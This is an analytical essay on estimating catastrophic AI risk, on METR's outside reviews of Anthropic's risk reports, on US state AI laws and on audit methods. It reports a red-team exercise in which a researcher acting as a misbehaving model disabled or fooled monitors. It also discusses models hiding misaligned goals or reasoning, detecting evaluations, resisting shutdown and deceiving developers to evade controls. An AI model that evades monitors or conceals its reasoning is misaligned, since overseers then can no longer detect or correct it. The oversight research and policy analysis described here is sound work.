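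P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The nonprofit SaferAI also cites nuclear power and aviation to justify its scenario models, which combine experts' estimates for each step of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a numerical prediction can fail visibly. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, reviewers know something is wrong with the model. WASH-1400 provides another reason to attempt numerical estimates, since it identified the importance of small leaks even though its total was unreliable. An AI developer might likewise learn which safeguard matters most long before it could trust the overall probability.

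Murray and colleagues concede that there is too little data on harm caused by AI to validate most risk models. The shortage is partly a matter of choice, as it was at NASA. A developer can't measure how often its models cause catastrophes, but it can record how often its filters are running and what share of planted incidents its monitors catch. Risk estimates could use these figures the way reactor studies use failure rates for pumps and valves.

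Attackers are harder to account for than equipment failures, because they look for a system's weakest point and can try another method when one fails. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and may then share the method. The possible misuses are also hard to list in advance, because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature for this reason. A misaligned model could be hard to account for in the same way if it looked for gaps in its developer's monitoring.

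Developers also replace models within months. For the rockets and the Shuttle that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the risk of loss typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each hidden fault once it appeared. A new AI model may bring new faults before developers have found the old ones. How much this matters depends on how new the design is. The early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in a hurry, began with about ten times the risk that known faults would have caused. The American Delta, which reused an earlier rocket's design and replaced its unreliable parts, began with almost no extra risk. In arguing from continuity, Anthropic is in effect claiming that each new model, like Delta, builds on an earlier design and so starts with little extra risk.

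Common-cause failure is probably the most serious problem for estimates of loss-of-control risk. Copies of one model may do the work, monitor it and review the records, so a single blind spot can cause all three to fail. Anthropic's new monitor had this weakness when it missed the Mythos 5 breach. A developer that multiplied the failure rates of such safeguards as if they were independent would repeat the mistake that undermined the AEC's estimate in the 1960s.

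Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding an explicit margin for unknown risks, based on how much earlier estimates understated the risk. If an AI developer calculated a risk of 1 in 10,000 from the dangers it had modelled, a tenfold margin would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000. Even that could be too low, because the margin is based on experience with machines that nobody was trying to defeat.

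## What outside reviewers were shown and what they found

Feynman and the Lewis group could talk to people as well as read documents, but outsiders who examine an AI developer's risk report see only what the developer agrees to show them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review in version 3.0 of its policy.

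Most of the reviews so far come from METR. The organisation is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports five times. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low but objected to something in Anthropic's argument.

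| METR's review | What METR worked from | View of the conclusion | View of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, interviews | Agrees | Mostly adequate |
| March 2026: sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agrees | Significant issues |
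| May 2026: automated R&D, February report | Report, unpublished supplement, survey questions | Agrees, because of other evidence | Doesn't support the conclusion |
| October 2026: misalignment, August report | The report alone | Agrees | Questions the method |
| November 2026: automated R&D, August report | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Agrees, but thinks a warning threshold may have been crossed | Public version understates the acceleration |

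In the first three reviews, METR judged each of Anthropic's main claims on three separate questions: whether the evidence was clear and complete, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR believed it. An objection counted as "critical" only if it made METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, and METR recorded no critical objections. METR could therefore raise many "significant" objections to a report and still agree with its main conclusion.

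### Two reviews of sabotage risk

For the pilot report, METR read the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Bowman and colleagues name Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as the internal reviewers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also describes an "assurance checklist", in which METR asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions it expected to rely on. Anthropic's answers have not been published. METR followed up on several points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

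These exchanges changed both documents. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR found Anthropic's redactions justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public note that it had shared an estimate of how much the effective computing power behind Opus 4 had grown.

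The main remaining disagreement was about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that pursuing a misaligned goal might take so little reasoning that the model would never need to write it down, though METR thought this unlikely given experience with earlier models and the limits of Opus 4. METR called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later, so its verdict is as loosely worded as Anthropic's.

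METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is more critical. METR accepted the risk estimate of "very low but not negligible", but said it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. That claim was the predecessor of August's Claim 1, on which most of the later argument depends. METR suspected that the model could tell when scenarios in the assessment were artificial. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more.

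METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had given little evidence of an upper limit on Opus 4.6's capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey and made few testable predictions about long tasks. It also hadn't tried training the model to conceal things, which would have shown how good at concealment the model could become. Finally, Anthropic never specified how often a model would have to misbehave before this counted as a sign of dangerous goals, so it hadn't identified observations that could count against its assessment.

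Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR could read all five. It thought that disclosing them would do the company some harm without telling the public much about the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

### Automated research and a survey of 16 employees

The May review covers the "very low" rating for automated R&D in the February report. As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reconstructs it, Anthropic's case had four steps:

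1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early proxy for automation in other fields.
2. Opus 4.6 can't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. It therefore isn't close to fully automating AI research.
4. The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees as evidence for the second step, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software.

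The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. Even if everyone had chosen it, the result couldn't have established that anything was very unlikely.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to Anthropic, the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model when they reconsidered. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, and employees may be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

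The survey's wording could also have influenced respondents. Its title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's next level of safety protections, and staff read in the opening that their answers would help to rule it in or out. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, because its own randomised trials had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers about how AI affects people's own work.

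Two of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. One was that Anthropic asserted, without argument, that automation of AI research would come before dangerous automation elsewhere. METR thinks this assumption is probably right but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of AI and expert performance in several fields.

The other gap lies between the third step and the fourth. AI can speed up research enormously without fully automating it. Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time on coding, experiments and analysis, and 20% on deciding what to study. If AI makes the coding, experiments and analysis ten times as fast, a project takes

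0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28

of its former time. Research then runs about 3.6 times as fast, well beyond the doubling that Anthropic calls a "dramatic acceleration", although people still choose every project.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. The absence of reports is better evidence here than it was for sabotage, because a model that automated a whole field would be hard to overlook. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the original report.

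METR published two versions of this review and recommends the original. After the survey follow-up, one of the five respondents had still not directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR learned this from private correspondence and treated it as a significant issue in the original review. The updated version omits this issue and one minor issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. The other objections and the verdict are the same in both versions, since Anthropic's expected changes added no new evidence about the model.

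Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review, but METR says Anthropic neither used that right nor redacted anything. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so suppressing it would have been conspicuous. Still, METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The review began on 6 March and was published on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

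### Being right and showing it

A hypothetical example shows the difference between METR's two judgements. Suppose that before reading the report, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can automate research. Because the survey question is so coarse, the survey result would occur 95% of the time if the model couldn't automate research and 60% of the time if it could. The report then lowers the reader's estimate only to about 21%.

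Another reader, who has tested the model and watched it in public use, puts the chance at 2% before reading the same report and at about 1.3% afterward. This reader can agree that the chance is very low, but almost all of that confidence came from their own testing and observation rather than from the report.

METR was in the second reader's position with Opus 4.6. Reviewers won't always be, because outside evidence takes months to accumulate and exists only for models that the public can use. The August report, for example, covers Model 2, which is unreleased and has no public record. If the report's argument about such a model is inadequate, outsiders have little reason to accept the rating, even if it is correct.

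### Reviewing the misalignment argument from its text

In their October review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's report. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. In May, METR had also agreed with the "low" rating without endorsing how Anthropic arrived at it.

A reader who has only the text can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but will find it much harder to judge whether the claims are true. The earlier reviews show what can be missing from a published report.

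While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR learned privately that Anthropic's scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of its training environments. Anthropic had checked these by hand, and they looked no worse than the rest. METR also learned of faults in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered faults.

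Private information also helped Anthropic's case. METR dropped one objection, about why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, after Anthropic explained the cause, and it downgraded another. A review of the text alone can therefore be too harsh or too lenient, and readers can't tell which.

Even with better access, METR could not have learned of the January breach from Anthropic's answers, because Anthropic didn't yet know about it when METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report.

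Claude's review of the alignment assessment, which Anthropic included in the August report, is an unusual internal check. People can check a model's criticism, so it can be useful whatever the model's motives, but the model's approval is much less useful because it is weak evidence if Claim 1 is false.

### What the private version added on automated research

The public version of the August report acknowledged that AI had sped up Anthropic's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor matters because a doubling is the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by the time Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

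The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate of acceleration just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

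The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold, an omission no outsider could have detected from the published version alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

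METR made this comparison as part of a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined unpublished data on model performance, training methods and computing power, and conducted about 15 interviews. Its main findings, as thezvi quotes them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, were:

- By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
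- Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This complicates the comparison with the threshold. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the rate to

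1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times its former level. Whether Anthropic has crossed the line could then depend on whether the other causes count. Ajeya Cotra of METR, reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 allows either answer.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models, to which METR had access. The index may also exaggerate progress, since it covers easily checked tasks, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

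Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May it had also discounted a staff survey that pointed the other way, towards low risk.

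The public can check much less of this work than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader of the full, roughly 100-page document might have reached a different conclusion.

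Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since the acceleration is the danger under review. But withholding the explanation means readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. McCandlish also promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

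### Reviews of the biological and chemical evidence

METR has left the weapons sections of Anthropic's reports to other reviewers. One outside review used only public evidence to assess the decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The reviewers agreed that the model probably had not crossed it, but thought the evaluation was too shallow for more powerful models. The expert judgements behind the decision may have come from fewer than ten people, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

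The reviewers also found that the automated tests meant to detect improvements in models were out of date. Models had improved since the newest test they knew of, a task in analysing and designing RNA sequences, appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026.

Their third complaint was that the RNA task gave people more resources than it gave the model. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, so the human work would cost $300 to $750. They estimated that people had between two and ten times the model's resources overall.

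A model that runs out of its token budget can look less capable than it is. The reviewers suggested that Anthropic show how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score were still rising at one million tokens, the test would not have reached the limit of the model's ability, and a low score would be poor evidence that the threshold was safe.

They were most concerned that Anthropic had apparently asked no third party to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it had given outsiders a near-final version for other risks. The nonprofit SecureBio has since begun to fill part of this gap. It published a pilot review of the weapons evidence in the February report and is now examining the same chapter of the August one, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval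 to publish, a restriction similar to the veto METR worked under in May.

### An assessment that didn't start from a company's text

A reviewer of a risk report inherits the company's choice of threats, evidence and definitions. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it aimed to avoid this by assessing whole companies itself and combining the results into a picture of the industry.

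The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR ran its own tests, studied unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled their AI agents, and asked whether agents inside an AI company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately.

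Each company received a private report and could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose, but it had no editorial control over the public version, according to METR's announcement, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (Backlist). METR added that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had kept anything important to the conclusions out of the public version. These terms were better for outside readers than those of the November study at Anthropic, where the most informative evidence was missing.

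This kind of access also allowed experiments that a report review could not include. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model to test whether the company's monitors would notice. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught the attempt almost at once.

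METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, because the models do much of their thinking in writing. That conclusion depends on the same ability as Claim 1. A model that could plan the attack without writing the plan down would be closer to the human researcher, who succeeded. The test was still more informative than a general statement that monitoring works, because it showed which safeguard mattered and how it might fail.

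The report covers four companies over one month, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Participation was voluntary, so a developer with more to hide could have declined.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic as a first step towards slowing AI development. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had started. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague.

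The six evaluators don't have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will usually try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

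The publication terms are much better than the earlier ones. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

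The November study doesn't show how these terms work in practice. McCandlish said it was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and started well before it. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the study. The terms would get a real test if the embedded team wrote a report that Anthropic disliked.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where Anthropic sets a narrow task and must approve publication. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, but Anthropic appears to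 have been the only one of the two with evaluators in place by mid-October.

The evaluators' independence remains a problem because each company chooses its own and could choose others next time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. A bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners.

Six people can also read only a small share of the material. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If each of them read 100 transcripts a day for 250 days a year, together they would read 150,000 a year, or about one in 3,200 of the 481 million that Anthropic searched after its hacking incidents. They will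 have to sample the transcripts or rely on AI models to read the rest.

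## What laws require and what an auditor could check

METR's evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation, but laws in California, New York and Illinois require some reporting from every large developer. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit. No law or code described here requires a developer to quantify the probability of a catastrophe.

### What each instrument requires

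California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern for the other state laws. The Illinois act closely tracks both SB 53 and New York's amended law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three apply their main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain scale. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and any role outsiders played. It must also give the state, but not the public, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

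The official texts of the two newer laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California added two laws about auditors in September 2026, and CalMatters reproduces them in *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is not tied to a binding law. The Associated Press described its contents in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

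| Instrument | Status | Risk estimates | Outside checks | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act | Probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or words | Independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions | Full report to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |
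| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of assessments and results | Developer discloses how far outsiders were involved | Framework and summaries for each new model |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enforcement from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 | As in SB 53, but machine-readable | Annual independent audit of compliance | As in SB 53, plus a redacted audit report within 30 days |
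| SB 813 (California) | State must set criteria by January 2028 | None | State designates expert verifiers; using one is optional | Verifiers describe their methods to the state each year |
| AB 1405 (California) | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | None | Auditors of compliance with state law must register and be independent | Public register of auditors; the audit report goes to the client |
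| White House accord | Signed September 2026; legally unenforceable | None reported | External auditor | None reported |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a number. A developer must estimate both probability and severity, but may express the result as a word such as "moderate". The state laws give numbers for the harm but not for its probability, which only has to be "foreseeable and material". A developer could comply with all of them by publishing ratings such as "very low".

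Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the Illinois audit shifts from asking companies to document their risk management to asking them to show that it works as intended. This is an improvement, and an audit would probably expose a filter that wasn't running. But the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework. If that framework calls for a verbal rating based on staff judgement, the developer can pass the audit even if the rating is badly wrong.

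New York and Illinois also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition should deter developers from hiding known dangers, but it is a weak check on ratings because a prosecutor would first have to establish what "very low" means. An estimate of "below 1%" would be easier to prove wrong, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer words to numbers. The exception should protect a carefully reasoned number that turns out to be mistaken. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

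Incident reports could give regulators evidence against a rating. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours to file one, and California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). However, developers mostly don't have to report the near misses that are most useful for checking an estimate. A "critical safety incident" under the Illinois and New York laws generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four breaches of outside organisations probably wouldn't have qualified, and neither would its eleven months without biological filters on contractor platforms.

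Federal law could displace these requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will accept compliance with designated federal rules instead, provided that they include independent audits at least as strict as its own. New York has a similar clause, but only for incident reports. Both clauses depend on Congress leaving the state laws in place. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for federal legislation to override conflicting state AI laws. Such a statute could abolish the Illinois audit without replacing it.

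### Numerical risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which a developer or regulator would not accept an activity. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts it with a capability threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-1, which concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

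"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly state how much risk is too much, but are harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

A made-up case shows how the conversion works. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.005 expected successful attacks a year. Ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success without AI, and safeguards remove 80% of the added risk. If *u* is the uplift ratio, the limit is

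10 × 0.001 × (u − 1) × 0.2 ≤ 0.005

so *u* can be at most 3.5. The developer can then test for a 3.5-fold uplift, which is much easier than testing for a catastrophe. If 20 people a year attempt an attack, however, the maximum falls to 2.25. The laboratory trial with 153 novices gave an upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task. If that were the right measure of uplift, the same result would clear a model under the first assumption and fail to clear it under the second.

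Even a rough threshold can improve decisions. It separates the value judgement of how much risk people should accept from the factual question of how much risk there is. It also lets a developer compare different kinds of danger and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. A threshold can also be set in advance, and Ziosi and colleagues describe how standard risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risk. Without such criteria, a developer can decide what counts as "low" after seeing the result.

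The case against a binding threshold is that current estimates are too uncertain to enforce it. Anthropic's August figures for novel weapons imply a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, assuming ten potential attackers. A legal limit of 1 in 1,000 would fall inside that range, so whether the company complied would depend on which inputs it chose, and it would have a strong incentive to choose low ones. NASA's managers adopted a risk figure for the Shuttle that the record of earlier rockets contradicted, even though they had no legal limit to meet.

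A regulator could get some of the benefit of a strict risk limit without imposing one. For instance, it could require extra safeguards or a public explanation whenever the upper end of a developer's estimated risk range crossed a threshold. The developer would then have a reason to reduce its uncertainty, but it might also be tempted to publish a range that was too narrow.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think governments are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and that thresholds should guide decisions more directly if estimates become more reliable. There is also a practical reason to involve governments, because no company can decide alone how to divide a limit for the whole industry. Even if five developers each stay just below 1 in 10,000, their combined risk can approach 1 in 2,000.

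### The prospectus as a risk disclosure

Anthropic's share prospectus also describes the company's risks, but under stricter legal conditions. Risk factors take up about 80 of its 261 main pages, compared with 48 for the description of the business, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of 277 pages to its risk factors. Anthropic warns that its models could resist being shut down or conceal information. The Associated Press article *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company also warns its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

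Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement for a share offering, which includes the prospectus. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company therefore has much more to lose from leaving a danger out of a prospectus than from leaving it out of a voluntary risk report.

Securities law mainly punishes companies for warning too little. A company that lists human extinction among its risks is better protected against claims that it omitted the risk, whether it thinks the chance is 10% or one in a million. None of the warnings that Reuters quotes includes a probability, and companies have good legal reasons to leave probabilities out. An investor could challenge a published probability as misleading, and the company would gain little by including it. US law gives listed companies some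 protection for forward-looking statements, but not in initial public offerings.

Reuters gives one number, a personal estimate from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher and one of the internal reviewers of the 2025 sabotage report. He puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Neither this nor Dario Amodei's 25% is an estimate for Anthropic's current models.

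An auditor could compare the prospectus with the August risk report. In the prospectus, Anthropic called its models' possible awareness of evaluations a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the risk report, it argued that this awareness only partly undermined its alignment assessment. Both statements can be true, but an auditor should ask whether the company relied on the same evidence when it stressed the problem to investors and played it down to everyone else.

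### Six checks

An auditor with enough access could do much more than compare documents. The table lists six checks, which differ considerably in how much the auditor must trust the developer.

| Check | Access needed | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the risk model | Inputs, formulas and the reason for each input | Whether the conclusion follows from the inputs |
| Vary the key assumptions | The same, with a plausible range for each input | Which assumptions the rating depends on |
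| Rerun tests | The exact model version, prompts, tools and scoring rules | Whether the results can be reproduced and survive small changes |
| Sample records | Complete logs, and a list of every system that should produce them | Whether incidents and safeguard failures were counted correctly |
| Plant known faults | Permission to insert them without warning the monitoring staff | What share of failures the developer detects |
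| Compare predictions with events | Dated forecasts and later incident records | Whether earlier estimates were too high or too low |

Recalculation is the easiest check, and it can find real mistakes. thezvi noticed from the published text alone that Anthropic's total risk couldn't be smaller than its largest part. An auditor with a spreadsheet of the inputs could check more, but still wouldn't know whether the inputs were right.

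Varying the assumptions helps with that, because some inputs don't need to be known precisely. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's models lack strong covert capabilities and 2% if they have them. Someone wants to know whether the total exceeds 0.5%. If *c* is the chance that the models have such capabilities, the break-even point is

(1 − c) × 0.01% + c × 2% = 0.5%

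which gives a *c* of about 25%. The auditor now only has to judge whether the chance is clearly below one in four. If reasonable experts disagree even about that, the rating isn't supported, and the audit has found the question on which more evidence would be most valuable.

An auditor who reruns a test has to allow for chance. If a developer recorded 12 failures in 1,000 runs and the auditor records 25, a gap this large would arise only about 3% of the time if the true rates were equal. That would justify investigating the gap but not accusing the developer. An exact rerun repeats any flaw in the test, so the auditor should change details that ought not to matter, such as the wording of the instructions, and see whether the failure rate changes a lot.

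An auditor who checks records has to choose the sample, and rarer problems require larger samples. By the rule of three, a random sample of about 3,000 records has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a problem that affects one record in 1,000. But sampling the filter logs can't reveal traffic that never reached them, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms. To find that traffic, the auditor would have to start from another list, such as billing records or access keys, and check that each route to the model appears in the logs.

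Two independent searches of the same records can also show how many incidents both of them missed. If the developer's search finds 20 incidents, the auditor's finds 15, and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The searches found 23 different incidents between them, so about two are probably still missing. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, requires the searches to be independent. If both relied on Claude to read the transcripts, they would tend to miss the same cases, and the estimate would be too low.

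An auditor can measure detection more directly by planting faults. If monitors catch 48 out of 60, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 88%. Eight confirmed real incidents would then suggest a true total of about 9 to 12, as long as real failures are no harder to detect than planted ones. The auditor should choose the faults and their timing, since staff who know about a test will watch more closely than usual.

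The last check requires the developer to make short-term forecasts like those suggested earlier for risk reports. Some forecasts could help attackers if published, such as how long red teams will need to get past the filters. The developer could give these to the auditor in a sealed file, and the auditor could later report how accurate they were.

Illinois's auditors may be unable to carry out all six. The law gives them "all materials reasonably necessary" to assess compliance, including unredacted documents, but doesn't expressly mention running the models or planting faults. Developers and auditors could agree to allow both in their contracts. Without such an agreement, the audit may mainly be a review of documents and internal controls.

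### Secrecy and dangerous information

A risk assessment contains several kinds of information that developers have good reason to keep secret. For example, an account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors, and a list of successful attacks on a biological filter could help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

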